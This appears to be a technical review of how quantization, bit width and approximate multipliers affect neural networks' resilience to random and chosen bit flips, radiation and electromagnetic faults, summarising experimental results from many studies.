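The calculation assumes that every stored bit flips independently with the same probability p. This assumption fits isolated particle strikes on memory better than a failed memory line, which corrupts many neighbouring bits together. The calculation covers faults in stored parameters but not in activations or arithmetic circuits. It also excludes infinities and invalid numbers in floating point, so it understates the damage to that format, which already ranks last.

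For b-bit integers, the main term of the squared error is

p(1 − p) × (4ᵇ − 1)/3 × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

where the x's are the activations. The middle factor is the sum of the squared bit values 1, 4, 16 and so on. At 8 bits it is 21,845, and the top bit alone contributes 16,384 of that, or 75%. A second term, proportional to p², covers errors that tend to push the sum in the same direction.

The theory gives no real reason to prefer 4-bit integers to 16-bit ones. The middle factor is only 85 at 4 bits and about 1.4 billion at 16, but the formula measures errors in steps, and the steps of a 4-bit format are far larger when both formats cover the same range. Dividing the factor by 4ᵇ, the square of the number of values, gives 0.332 at 4 bits and 0.333 at both 8 and 16. The effect of bit width therefore nearly cancels in the squared error, as it does in the average damage.

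Binary weights do worse by this measure, since each flip crosses the entire range. They do better when the error is compared with the weights themselves, because every binary weight sits at one end of its range, while most weights in a longer format are small compared with that format's range. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) reports a signal-to-error ratio of −0.65 decibels for quantized weights with 1% of bits flipped, which means the squared errors were about 16% larger than the squared weights. The integer formula gives that ratio if a typical weight is about 5% of the range. For binary weights at the same flip rate, the squared errors would be about 4% of the squared weights.

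Affine quantization ranks below plain integers because all the weights in a layer usually share one scale and one zero point. Take a neuron with 100 inputs, each with an activation of 1. A flip in the top bit of one 8-bit weight changes the neuron's sum by 128 steps. A flip in the top bit of the zero point shifts all 100 weights, which changes the sum by 12,800 steps, and it also affects every other neuron in the layer. After ReLU no activation is negative, so these shifts can't cancel out. A flip in the scale can be worse, because the scale is normally a floating-point number and a flipped exponent bit can multiply the whole layer's output by an enormous factor.

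Random flips rarely hit the shared scale or zero point. In a layer with 10,000 8-bit weights, an 8-bit zero point and a 32-bit scale, the two shared numbers take up 40 of 80,040 bits, so a random flip hits one of them about once in 2,000 times. Protecting them also adds little overhead with an error-correcting code, which uses extra check bits to let the hardware find and repair flipped bits. Bacellar and colleagues show that if the shared numbers stay correct, the remaining error has the same form as for plain integers.

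Small networks are at greater risk because numbers outside the 8-bit weights take up a larger share of their memory. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) tests random flips in six image and speech networks and four language models. In the image and speech networks, 8-bit integers made up between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits, and higher-precision numbers made up the rest. After up to 64 random flips, the median accuracy of most of the ten models had barely changed. The exception was DS-CNN, a small network whose higher-precision numbers were more likely to be hit, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing in 33.4% of runs.

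Bacellar and colleagues tested their ranking on small networks for images, speech commands and machine sounds. Floating-point models dropped to guessing when about one bit in 100,000 flipped, while binary models remained usable up to about one in 1,000. All the integer models used affine quantization, because plain integers were not accurate enough even without faults. The results support ranking binary models at the top and floating-point models at the bottom, but only theory supports ranking plain integers above affine quantization.

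### Random flips and chosen flips

A bound on each error helps against random flips because such flips usually land on weights that matter little. Rahaman and Bhunia (2026), in *LEAN*, estimate that in ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, the most sensitive 1% account for 19.5% of the damage that sign-bit flips could do. The median weight is at least 10,000 times less sensitive than the most sensitive one. Random errors also partly cancel. If 100 errors of equal size have random signs, their sum is typically about 10 times the size of one error, whereas it would be 100 times if they all had the same sign.

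The 8-bit format limits how far a flip can move each weight, but not how strongly the network reacts, and an attacker who can choose the bits can pick flips whose effects add up. *DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites an attack that reduced a quantized ResNet-18's accuracy from 68.9% to 0.1% with 13 flips. With 1,000 classes, random guessing would also achieve 0.1%. If the weights are 8 bits long, 13 flips amount to about one stored bit in seven million.

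The bound can even make such faults harder to notice. In a floating-point network, software can catch many serious faults by checking whether a layer's outputs exceed their normal range. When Li and colleagues tried this check on an 8-bit classifier, the largest activation was within the normal range in every case where a fault had caused a failure.

Rahaman and Bhunia tested both chosen and random flips on an 8-bit ResNet-18 that sorts small photographs into ten classes with 95% accuracy. Ten chosen flips cut its accuracy to 41%, and 25 cut it to 11%. In a separate test, they protected the most sensitive 20% of the weights and flipped 6% of the bits in the rest at random, roughly four million flips. Accuracy fell only to 88%, a surprisingly small drop given that *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* found errors larger than the weights at a flip rate of 1%. The result may understate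 the damage that random flips usually do at that rate, because the most sensitive weights were protected and the figure comes from a single run.

Training can also make a network less sensitive to random flips. *MCEL* (Yayla and Kumar, 2026), for example, does this by widening the gap between the network's highest output score and the others.

### Protecting 8-bit and 3-bit models

LEAN is a training method meant to reduce the overhead of protecting stored weights. It adds ten rounds of training that penalise both outlying weights that stretch a layer's range and a strong influence of the most sensitive weights on the network's error. On nine image classifiers, it reduced the number of highly sensitive weights by a factor of 5 to 13 and lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 points.

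Rahaman and Bhunia confirmed the effect by actually flipping sign bits in ResNet-18, one at a time. For the 100 most damaging weights they found, the average increase in the network's error per flip fell from 0.031 to 0.009. Penalising outliers alone reduced it to 0.012, so most of the gain came from narrowing the range, which reduces how far a flipped bit can move a weight. The other penalty, used alone at the same strength, only reduced it to 0.030.

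Training alone did not stop an attacker. The LEAN model still had 81% accuracy after ten chosen flips, about twice that of the normal model, but it was down to guessing after 50. The two models differed much more once an error-correcting code covered the most sensitive 1% of the weights:

| Chosen flips, with the 1% code | Normal 8-bit model | 8-bit model with LEAN |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 95% |
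| 200 | 26% | 95% |
| 300 | 17% | 95% |
| 500 | 10% | 94% |

In the normal model, flipping bits in the weights just outside the protected 1% does nearly as much damage as flipping bits in those inside it, so the attacker targets them instead. LEAN leaves few such weights. Rahaman and Bhunia trained the LEAN model three times, and all three versions kept at least 94% accuracy after 300 flips, but one dropped to chance after 500.

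The check bits take up no extra memory, because they replace the lowest bits of insensitive weights, where an error of a few steps has no visible effect on accuracy. For one fixed level of protection, the code used 18.0% of the weight bits in the normal model but only 4.8% in a LEAN model. The experiments did not simulate the code. They assumed that it repairs every flip in a protected bit, which holds only if the attacker can't put more than 12 errors into one 127-bit block before the hardware corrects it.

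Rahaman and Bhunia also built a shorter format that gives the most sensitive weights 8 bits and most of the others 3, for an average of 3.29 bits per weight. The larger ResNet-50 scored 77.2% in this format, compared with 80.7% at 8 bits. But the 1% code no longer protected the models, and the ten-class ResNet-18 fell to 14% accuracy after 100 chosen flips. In a 3-bit integer, one bit in three is a sign bit, and flipping it moves the weight by half the range. Almost every weight is then worth attacking, so protecting a small group of them is not enough.

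A second code over the sign bits, together with smaller steps for the short weights, raised the total to 3.63 bits per weight. With these changes, ResNet-18 kept 90% accuracy after 500 flips. The same protection worked less well on harder tasks. With 100 classes instead of ten, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 73% after 100 flips to 38% after 500. For models with 1,000 classes, Rahaman and Bhunia strengthened the codes further, to 4.09 bits per weight, still about half the size of the 8-bit models. After 500 flips, VGG-16 had lost no accuracy and ResNet-34 had lost one point, but ResNet-18 had lost 14 points and ResNet-50 had lost 13. The smaller steps had lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about five points before any bit flipped.

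## Fewer bits: experiments that point both ways

Bit-flip arithmetic gives a baseline for how shorter integers should affect a network's vulnerability to faults. Flipping the top bit changes a value by half the format's range, flipping the next bit changes it by a quarter, and so on. If an 8-bit and a 4-bit format cover the same range, the 4-bit format keeps the four most damaging bits and drops the four least damaging. A random flip is then up to twice as likely to hit a damaging bit, so halving the bit width should multiply the share of critical faults by between 1 and 2, provided the network reacts to an error of a given size in the same way at both widths.

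Two studies of LeNet-5 on handwritten digits compared 16-bit with 8-bit integers in a simulated systolic array. Harmful faults were 1.65 times as common at 8 bits as at 16 bits in one study, and about half as common in the other.

### Faults in activations

Taheri, Cherezova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of Activation Fault Reliability in Quantized Systolic Array-Based DNN Accelerators*, followed the campaign pattern described earlier, flipping one random activation bit at a time. They tested LeNet-5 on handwritten digits and the larger AlexNet on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. A fault was critical if it led to misclassification. The shares of critical faults in four of the layers were:

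| Layer | 8 bits | 7 bits | 6 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, first convolutional | 0.31% | 0.52% | 1.37% | 3.27% | 9.12% |
| LeNet-5, second fully connected | 1.60% | 2.41% | 5.88% | 16.31% | 25.50% |
| AlexNet, second convolutional | 0.58% | 1.05% | 1.35% | 1.66% | 4.11% |
| AlexNet, first fully connected | 3.02% | 4.95% | 8.15% | 16.38% | 31.19% |

The share rose at every step in all ten layers listed by Taheri, whose thesis includes the study. Between 8 and 4 bits, the increase ranged from 7-fold in AlexNet's second convolutional layer to 32-fold in LeNet-5's. Under the baseline, the share could at most double, so larger flips alone can't explain these results. The networks must also have become more sensitive to errors of the same size.

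Coarse rounding may have left more images close to the border between two classes, where a smaller error is enough to change the answer. Confirming this would require measuring how far the images are from that border. Fault-free accuracy barely reflected the rise in critical faults. LeNet-5's accuracy fell from 94.02% at 8 bits to 93.52% at 6 bits, while critical faults in its second fully connected layer more than tripled.

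The way critical faults were counted might explain a small part of the rise. If the simulator compared faulty outputs with the correct labels, it could have attributed to faults the misclassifications that rounding alone had caused. But between 8 and 4 bits, fault-free accuracy fell by only 4.4 percentage points in LeNet-5 and 3.9 in AlexNet, while the share of critical faults rose by up to 24 and 28 points respectively.

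For the step from 16 to 8 bits, Taheri gives only whole-network rates for LeNet-5. The SDC-1 rate, the share of faults that change the top-ranked class, rose from 3.18% to 5.24%, a factor of 1.65, which fits the baseline. But the 8-bit rate doesn't match the layer results, where no listed layer of the 8-bit LeNet-5 had more than 1.67% critical faults. Faults in the output layer, which the list omits, might explain the difference. If they don't, the two sets of figures count faults differently and can't be combined into a single curve from 16 bits down to 4.

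Taheri also injected permanent faults into LeNet-5 with the SAFFIRA simulator. The faults changed the predicted digit in 77.84% of cases at 16 bits and 87.70% at 8 bits. The direction is the same, but the size of the increase means little because the 8-bit result is close to the rate expected from answers unrelated to the image. With ten classes, such answers would differ from the original about 90% of the time.

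All these figures describe damage per fault, but an 8-bit activation also has half as many bits for particles to hit as a 16-bit one. If hits are proportional to bits, the 8-bit LeNet-5 would misclassify about 18% less often per hour, despite its higher SDC-1 rate. Going from 8 to 4 bits halves the exposure again, but critical faults rise so much that the failure rate per hour would still grow by a factor of 3.5 to 16, depending on the layer.

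### Faults in weight inputs

Pappalardo and colleagues injected faults into the weights entering the processing elements. With exact 8-bit arithmetic, 12.34% of faults were critical, compared with 23.24% with 16 bits. Masked faults, which leave every output probability unchanged, made up 64.65% with 8 bits and 47.58% with 16. Since the 8-bit weight inputs also have half as many bits, their rate of critical faults per hour would be about a quarter of the 16-bit rate.

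This improvement conflicts with the baseline. If 12.34% of faults are critical at 8 bits, between about 6% and 12% should be critical at 16 bits, because faults in the eight extra bits do the least damage. The measured share was about twice the top of that range.

Coarser rounding between layers could explain part of the result. An 8-bit activation has steps 256 times as large as a 16-bit one covering the same range, so more small errors disappear when the hardware rounds a layer's output, which would increase the number of masked faults. Rounding is a weaker explanation for the fall in critical faults, because a critical fault must change the predicted digit or reduce its confidence by more than 5%. Pappalardo and colleagues look for a mechanism only in their best approximate multiplier, so the halving with exact arithmetic remains unexplained.

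### Testing the explanations

Sampling error is too small to explain the disagreement. The percentages that Pappalardo and colleagues report imply about 2,400 injected faults per design. Even if they injected no more than that, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3 points at 99% confidence, and the measured difference is almost 11 points. Taheri's sample size, set for a 1% margin in the worst case, is also large enough to detect a difference of 2 points between rates this low.

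The definition of a critical fault is also unlikely to be the main cause. Pappalardo and colleagues count losses of confidence as well as changed digits, and such a measure could in principle move in the opposite direction from misclassifications. But Taheri's SDC-10% rate, which counts confidence changes of more than 10%, also rose, from 14.30% to 17.65%, although the same table contains the inconsistent SDC-5 rates noted earlier. Pappalardo and colleagues do not, however, separate changed digits from lost confidence, so the share of changed digits might have fallen less than the total, or risen.

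Taheri suggests that quantization reduces the harm from faults in weights by shrinking the memory, but makes networks more vulnerable to faults in activations and logic. A smaller memory does get hit less often. But that can't explain why the share of injected faults that were critical halved in Pappalardo and colleagues' results, because that share doesn't depend on how often faults occur.

Weights and activations may still differ in some other way. An array reuses a corrupted weight for several products, while a corrupted activation feeds into every neuron that reads it, but this difference doesn't obviously make shorter weights safer and shorter activations more dangerous. The two studies also used different simulators and separately trained networks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the fault location. Isolating it would require testing faults in both places at each bit width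 on a single trained network.

The training methods gave Taheri's 16-bit network an advantage. It went through quantization-aware training, which applies rounding during training so that the network can adapt to it. Taheri then shortened its integers to 8 bits and below by post-training quantization, which converts a finished network. The 8-bit version lost 1.4 points of fault-free accuracy. Pappalardo and colleagues used post-training quantization for both widths, and accuracy hardly changed (99.07% at 16 bits and 99.05% at 8). Training could therefore explain why 8 bits did worse in Taheri's study, but not why 8 bits did so much better than the baseline in Pappalardo's.

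Training can greatly affect how many faults a short format tolerates. *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025) describes a method that takes stuck bits into account during training and moves each weight to the nearest value those bits still allow. On CIFAR-10, the image classifier VGG-13 tolerated 20% stuck bits with 4-bit weights and 30% with 3-bit weights. The number of stuck bits per weight was nearly the same in both formats, 0.8 at 4 bits and 0.9 at 3 bits. The method suits permanent defects whose locations are known, but it can't prepare a network for one unpredictable flip.

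Scaling is harder to rule out, because small differences in scaling can matter more than the bit width. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* reports 2024 experiments with a method that multiplies and divides the weights by constants, using four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On average, the method raised accuracy with flipped bits by 42 to 43 points, whether the weights were 32-bit floating-point, 16-bit floating-point or fixed-point numbers. For fixed-point weights, a likely reason is that dividing a stored weight by a constant also divides any error in it.

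As described, neither LeNet-5 study changed its scaling with the bit width. Taheri divides the distance between a layer's smallest and largest values into equal steps. Pappalardo and colleagues rescale weights to between −1 and 1 before converting them, and activations to between −1 and 1 or between 0 and 1. If the simulators follow these descriptions, a flip in the top bit moves a value by the same share of its range at either width. The rescaling of sums between layers could still differ, and the published results aren't enough to tell whether it does.

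Bit width makes little difference when an experiment holds the bit position fixed. *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* describes a 2024 attack that mainly flips sign bits. It reduced the accuracy of 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit versions of MobileNetV2 to below 10% on a 100-class task.

### One electromagnetic pulse, four formats

The electromagnetic experiment by Breier and colleagues allows a more direct comparison because it used the same equipment to corrupt the same networks in four formats. Their memory chip held 4 megabytes, so they divided each network's weights into windows of that size and tested one window at a time. With 1,000 classes, random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

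| Network and format | Number of windows | Accuracy, first layers hit | Middle layers hit | Last layers hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 32-bit floating point | 127 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, 16-bit floating point | 64 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 32 | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 16 | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 7 | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
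| ResNet-50, 4-bit integer | 4 | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% |

Without faults, all four versions of VGG-11 scored about 68%, and both integer versions of ResNet-50 scored about 75%. The differences under faults therefore don't come from lower fault-free scores.

Integers have a clear advantage over 32-bit floating point. A single pulse was enough to ruin the 32-bit VGG-11, even though one window holds less than 1% of the network. The 8-bit version could lose a middle window with almost no effect, although each window holds four times as many weights.

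One reason is that damage can turn floating-point weights into invalid numbers, and any sum that includes an invalid number is invalid too. About 1.27% of the 32-bit weights in a damaged window became invalid. If these were scattered at random, 72% of neurons with 100 weights would have at least one. The share was only 0.10% for 16-bit floating point, whose exponent has five bits instead of eight. That was still enough to ruin VGG-11 when any window but the last was damaged. The last window held only 1.4 megabytes, and damaging it left accuracy at 62.84%.

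Breier and colleagues conclude that 8-bit integers offer the best balance of accuracy and resistance to pulses. Their data support this for a device that receives a pulse of this kind, but don't show that a 4-bit weight is inherently more vulnerable. A window holds twice as many 4-bit weights as 8-bit ones, and each corrupted byte damages two 4-bit weights. The pulse therefore hit a larger part of the 4-bit network. A fairer test of the format would corrupt the same number of weights, or the same fraction of the network, in both formats.

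Layer size also affects the comparison between networks. VGG-11 has one fully connected layer of about 98 megabytes at 8 bits, and Breier and colleagues estimate that a pulse changed only about 0.6% of its weights. The early convolutional layers are so small that one window contains all of them, and every later layer depends on their output. This explains why networks in the same format can lose almost no accuracy or nearly all of it, depending on where the pulse lands.

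### Radiation tests and smaller circuits

Particle beam tests measure the combined effect of how often particles hit a circuit and how much harm each hit does. Several beam tests of neural networks have used FPGAs, which are reconfigurable chips. An FPGA stores the layout of its circuit in memory cells, so a particle can change the circuit itself, and the change stays until the chip reloads its configuration. A larger design uses more of these cells, so there are more places where a hit can do damage.

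*How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability* (Libano, Rech and colleagues, 2021) reports neutron tests of designs at several precisions. An 8-bit integer design could complete over six times as many fault-free runs as a 32-bit floating-point one. This gain exceeds the fourfold reduction in bits per number, but integer arithmetic also needs less circuitry than floating point, and a faster design completes more runs before the next harmful hit. In the same tests, adding parallel circuits made a design more sensitive to radiation, but the gain in speed generally outweighed the extra hits.

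This result is useful to someone choosing a design for a satellite, but it doesn't show whether an individual fault did less damage at 8 bits.

In an earlier study, *Understanding the Impact of Quantization, Accuracy, and Radiation on the Reliability*, Libano, Wilson and colleagues used binary weights in a network's convolutional layers. This made the design 39% less sensitive to radiation but increased the portion of errors that caused misclassifications by 12%. If that 12% is a relative increase, the rate of misclassifications fell by about 32% (0.61 × 1.12 ≈ 0.68). If it means 12 percentage points, the outcome depends on the original portion. An increase from 10% to 22%, for instance, would raise the rate by about a third.

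Shorter integers reduced the circuitry in Taheri's FPGA designs. LeNet-5 needed 5,298 lookup tables (the small blocks that implement logic on an FPGA) at 16 bits, 3,475 at 8 bits and 2,114 at 4 bits. If configuration faults strike in proportion to the number of lookup tables, the 4-bit design would suffer 39% fewer than the 8-bit one. Taheri flipped bits in activations, not configuration bits, so the critical-fault shares given earlier don't measure how harmful configuration faults would be.

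Configuration faults matter because ordinary memory is often better protected. *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (2022) describes a beam test of a commercial accelerator on a chip that combines processors with an FPGA. Error correction protected the processors' caches well, and the accelerator's programmable logic was the most vulnerable part. Only a small portion of the upsets caused classification errors.

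The way software stores short integers can also change an experiment's result without changing the risk of failure. A program can keep each 4-bit weight in its own byte, leaving four bits as unused padding, or pack two weights into one byte. Guimarães and colleagues found that packing made networks on microcontrollers less resilient to accumulated flips, because it removed the padding, where flips do no harm. But packing also halves the memory the weights take up. If flips strike each bit at a constant rate, the packed version receives about half as many flips per hour, and both versions receive the same number of harmful ones.

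### Networks with one or two bits

At the shortest bit widths, the ranking can depend on whether one compares the accuracy lost or the accuracy remaining. In *Efficient Error-Tolerant Quantized Neural Network Accelerators*, Gambardella, Kappauf and colleagues (2019) studied networks with one- or two-bit weights and activations. They used an FPGA to emulate permanent errors by fixing all the outputs of one channel at a single value. A channel is the results that one group of convolutional weights produces across the image.

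They tested every channel of a CIFAR-10 classifier and recorded the worst result:

| Weights and activations | Fault-free accuracy | Accuracy with the worst stuck channel | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit weights, 1-bit activations | 79.22% | 73.01% | 6.21 points |
| 1-bit weights, 2-bit activations | 82.66% | 71.85% | 10.81 points |
| 2-bit weights, 2-bit activations | 84.29% | 74.18% | 10.11 points |

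The fully binary network lost the least accuracy, but the network with 2-bit weights and activations remained the most accurate even in its worst case. The comparison also puts networks with 2-bit activations at a disadvantage. Gambardella and colleagues in effect inject more faults into them, because fixing a 2-bit activation at one value fixes two bits.

Layer type mattered more than these differences in bit width. A second network, made only of fully connected layers and trained on handwritten digits, lost at most 0.09 points at any of the three precisions. Gambardella and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in fully connected layers, where a stuck neuron corrupts one value instead of a whole channel. The easier task may also have helped.

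They then calculated how much extra computation the CIFAR-10 network would need to keep its worst-case drop to about one point by running the most critical channels in triplicate. Tripling every channel would add 200% more operations. The binary network needed 130% more, the networks with 2-bit activations needed 168% to 169% more, and one with 4-bit weights and activations needed 160% more. The overhead therefore didn't rise or fall steadily as the number of bits increased.

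### Language models

Research on language models has mostly compared integers with floating point. *Not All Errors Are Equal* found that language models recovered better from bit flips in quantized integers than from flips in floating-point numbers. According to the paper, this agrees with the findings on precision in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025). Neither result shows whether 4-bit integers are more vulnerable than 8-bit ones.

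Accuracy scores may also miss some of the damage to language models. Sun and colleagues warn that these scores can make the models seem resilient to random flips when they are not. A multiple-choice test is scored only on the chosen answer, while a longer response has many more places for an error to appear.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* describes an experiment that shows both a drawback and a benefit of switching to integers. The experiment converted one type of layer in the small language model Phi from float16 to 8-bit integers. These layers compress a wide intermediate result back to the model's normal width, and were chosen because faults there had done the most harm. The experiment then injected single bit flips into activations while the model computed the first word or word fragment of its answer. The test questions came from ARC, which covers science, and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no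 questions.

| Test and format | Fault-free accuracy | Accuracy under faults | Fault vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, all float16 | 85.20% | 81.76% | 3.44 points |
| ARC, partly 8-bit | 84.39% | 83.01% | 1.38 points |
| BoolQ, all float16 | 84.00% | 79.35% | 4.65 points |
| BoolQ, partly 8-bit | 82.93% | 81.74% | 1.19 points |

Using integers in these layers cut fault vulnerability by 60% on ARC and 74% on BoolQ. The partly 8-bit model was also more accurate under faults, even though it was less accurate without them.

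But every result in the "under faults" column assumes that a fault occurs during the answer. When none occurs, the conversion lowers accuracy by 0.81 points on ARC and 1.07 on BoolQ. The partly 8-bit model would therefore have the higher average accuracy only if faults affected more than 39% of ARC answers or 31% of BoolQ answers. Soft errors are far rarer than that on working hardware, so savings in energy or memory, or the value of avoiding the worst errors, would have to justify the conversion.

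Chosen bit flips endanger language models as well as the image classifiers described earlier. In *SBFA* (2025), one flip in an 8-bit weight was often enough to destroy a model's accuracy, and the hardest cases required seven flips.

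## What approximate multipliers get wrong

An approximate multiplier gets some products wrong even when the hardware has no faults. The damage to a network depends on the average size of these errors and on whether they cancel when the chip adds hundreds of products.

### Leaving out partial products

A multiplier works like long multiplication on paper. To multiply 13 (1101 in binary) by 11 (1011), it makes one row for each bit of 1011. If the bit is 1, the row is a copy of 1101, shifted left to line up with that bit. If the bit is 0, the row is all zeros. Engineers call these rows partial products, and their sum is the answer.

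| Bit of 11 | Partial product | Value | Without the three right columns | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones: 1 | 0001101 | 13 | 0001000 | 8 |
| Twos: 1 | 0011010 | 26 | 0011000 | 24 |
| Fours: 0 | 0000000 | 0 | 0000000 | 0 |
| Eights: 1 | 1101000 | 104 | 1101000 | 104 |
| Sum | 10001111 | 143 | 10001000 | 136 |

Truncation, on the right, is the simplest approximation. The designer removes the circuitry for the rightmost columns, as in several of the multipliers tested in *Gradient Estimation Methods of Approximate Multipliers for High-Accuracy Retraining* (2025). In the example shown, the result is 7 too small.

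An 8-bit multiplier for unsigned numbers adds up 64 bits of partial products. Dropping the four rightmost columns removes ten of them. If all ten would have been 1, the product is 49 too small (1 + 2×2 + 3×4 + 4×8). Each bit is 1 for a quarter of all input pairs, so the average error is 12.25, or 0.019% of the 65,536 values a 16-bit product can take. *Using Libraries of Approximate Circuits in Design of Hardware Accelerators* (Mrazek, Sekanina and Vasicek, 2020) lists a multiplier with exactly these errors that uses 9.4% less power than the exact one.

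Designers can also simplify how the circuit generates the partial products or how it adds them. Taheri describes a 2-bit building block that gives 3 × 3 = 7. In binary, 7 is 111 and 9 is 1001, so the block needs three output bits instead of four. Logarithmic multipliers avoid partial products by adding approximate logarithms of the two inputs. The classic version, Mitchell's algorithm, gives 3 × 3 = 8, and according to Armeniakos and colleagues its errors are always negative.

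### The EvoApprox library

Most of the multipliers in fault studies come from EvoApprox, a library of circuits found by evolutionary search. In *EvoApprox8b*, Mrazek, Hrbacek and colleagues derived the original version's 471 8-bit multipliers from conventional designs. The 2020 version has 29,911.

The search represents a circuit as a list of integers that specify each logic gate's function and connections. It usually starts from an exact multiplier, changes a few integers at random and keeps the better of the old and new circuits. A typical run repeats this a million times to find the smallest circuit whose error stays within a chosen range. Two 8-bit inputs have only 65,536 combinations, so the search can test each circuit on all of them.

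EvoApproxLib, the library's website, lists power in milliwatts and area in square micrometres for each circuit, along with these error measures:

- **Mean absolute error (MAE)** is the average size of the error over all input pairs, as a percentage of the output range.
- **Worst-case error** is the largest error for any input pair, as a percentage of the same range.
- **Mean relative error** is the average of each error divided by the size of the correct product. When the correct product is 0, the divisor is 1.
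- **Error probability** is the share of input pairs that give a wrong product.

In the 4-bit example, products have a range of 256 values, so an error of 7 is 2.7% of the range and 4.9% of the correct product, 143. None of these measures shows whether the errors are mostly positive or mostly negative. They also weight every input pair equally, although a trained network uses some pairs far more often than others.

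### Accuracy lost with no fault present

Ahmadilivani and colleagues tested twelve approximate multipliers from the library in three 8-bit networks, using one multiplier throughout each network, without retraining. With exact multipliers, LeNet-5 classified 99.07% of handwritten digits correctly, while MinNet, a small network they designed, and ResNet-8 classified 80.07% and 84.31% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The table lists the multipliers in order of mean absolute error and gives the approximation loss in percentage points. A negative loss means accuracy rose.

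| Multiplier | MAE | Mean relative error | Power (mW) | LeNet-5 loss | MinNet loss | ResNet-8 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1KV6 (exact) | 0 | 0 | 0.425 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1KV8 | 0.0018% | 0.28% | 0.422 | 0.07 | −0.3 | −0.19 |
| 1KV9 | 0.0064% | 0.90% | 0.410 | 0.15 | 0.3 | −0.42 |
| 1KVA | 0.019% | 2.53% | 0.391 | 0.51 | 2.5 | −0.08 |
| 1KVM | 0.049% | 2.40% | 0.369 | 0.16 | −0.4 | 0.12 |
| 1KVP | 0.051% | 2.73% | 0.363 | 0.27 | −0.8 | −0.18 |
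| 1KVQ | 0.056% | 3.64% | 0.351 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 1L2J | 0.081% | 4.41% | 0.301 | 0.79 | 46.6 | 74.61 |
| 1KX5 | 0.15% | 8.93% | 0.289 | 1.77 | 5.5 | 5.48 |
| 1L2L | 0.23% | 12.26% | 0.200 | 3.81 | 61.5 | 73.73 |
| 1KXF | 0.34% | 15.72% | 0.237 | 1.57 | −1.2 | 8.45 |
| 1L2N | 0.52% | 27.44% | 0.126 | 15.92 | 65.9 | 74.52 |
| 1L12 | 3.08% | 135.77% | 0.052 | 75.66 | 66.4 | 74.49 |

For multipliers up to 1KVQ, the accuracy losses are small, and ResNet-8 loses almost nothing while its multipliers use up to 17% less power. The slight accuracy gains are probably chance, since small errors can change how borderline images are classified, for better or worse. The whole chip would save less than 17%, because much of its energy goes into memory and moving data.

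Beyond 1KVQ, mean error is no longer a useful guide to network accuracy. 1L2J has about a quarter of the mean error of 1KXF, and its worst-case error (0.39% against 1.37%) and mean relative error are also much lower. Yet ResNet-8 does no better than chance with 1L2J, while 1KXF lowers its accuracy by 8.45 points. An engineer who chose between them by any of these error measures would pick 1L2J, which also uses 27% more power.

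On LeNet-5, however, 1L2J does better than 1KXF. Recognizing handwritten digits is an easy task, and Armeniakos and colleagues warn that good results on it rarely carry over to harder datasets. Testing on LeNet-5 alone would not have revealed the problem with 1L2J.

The 2020 library paper has an even clearer example, from a different version of ResNet-8 with unsigned multipliers in its convolutional layers. This network was 82.85% accurate with exact 8-bit multipliers.

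| Multiplier | MAE | Worst-case error | Mean relative error | Error probability | ResNet-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved (DM1) | 0.20% | 0.89% | 4.73% | 98.16% | 62.13% |
| Broken-array | 0.20% | 0.78% | 3.43% | 94.34% | 16.34% |

The broken-array multiplier, which leaves out part of the circuit that adds partial products, ties on the first measure and is better on the other three. But its unsigned products can only be too small, so its errors never cancel.

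### Errors that add up and errors that cancel

Suppose one multiplier always gives a product that is 50 too small, and another gives a product that is equally likely to be 50 too small or 50 too large. Both have the same mean absolute error. In a sum of 576 products, a common length in convolutional layers, the first multiplier's errors add up to −28,800. The second multiplier's errors partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 50 × √576 = 1,200.

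Alahakoon, Saadat and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Multiplier Induced Error Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, turn this into a general formula. They describe a multiplier by its average signed error μ, called the bias (unrelated to the constant b that a neuron adds), and by the variance σ² of its errors around that average. If the errors of different products are uncorrelated, a sum of m products has

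expected squared error = mσ² + m²μ²

The variance term grows in proportion to the length of the sum and the bias term grows with its square, so the bias dominates once |μ| is well above σ/√m. With σ = 50 and m = 576, the two terms are equal at a bias of only about 2. Alahakoon and colleagues predict the damage to a whole network by multiplying this expression by the number of outputs in each layer and adding the results across layers.

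The formula was tested by adding random errors to every multiplication in three ResNets that classify ImageNet photographs. As the bias and variance of these errors increased, the share of images with the correct class among the network's top five fell from the high 80s to below 10%. The rank correlation between predicted error and accuracy was −0.86, so the formula ranked the settings well by accuracy.

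They also ran an adjustable logarithmic multiplier on an FPGA, and accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.5% as the predicted error fell. This result supports the formula, but not the claim that bias usually dominates. The multiplier's biases contributed well under 1% of the predicted error at realistic sum lengths, and nearly all the improvement came from lower variance. The setting with almost no bias reached only 75.8%, while the most accurate setting had more bias and less variance.

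The formula is also better at comparing multipliers within one network than at comparing networks. It predicts more accumulated error in deeper networks, and Alahakoon and colleagues did find that ResNet-50 failed earlier than the shallower ResNets. But in the 2020 library tests on CIFAR-10, the DM1 multiplier lowered accuracy by 20.7 points in ResNet-8 and by only 1.8 to 6.7 points in seven deeper ResNets.

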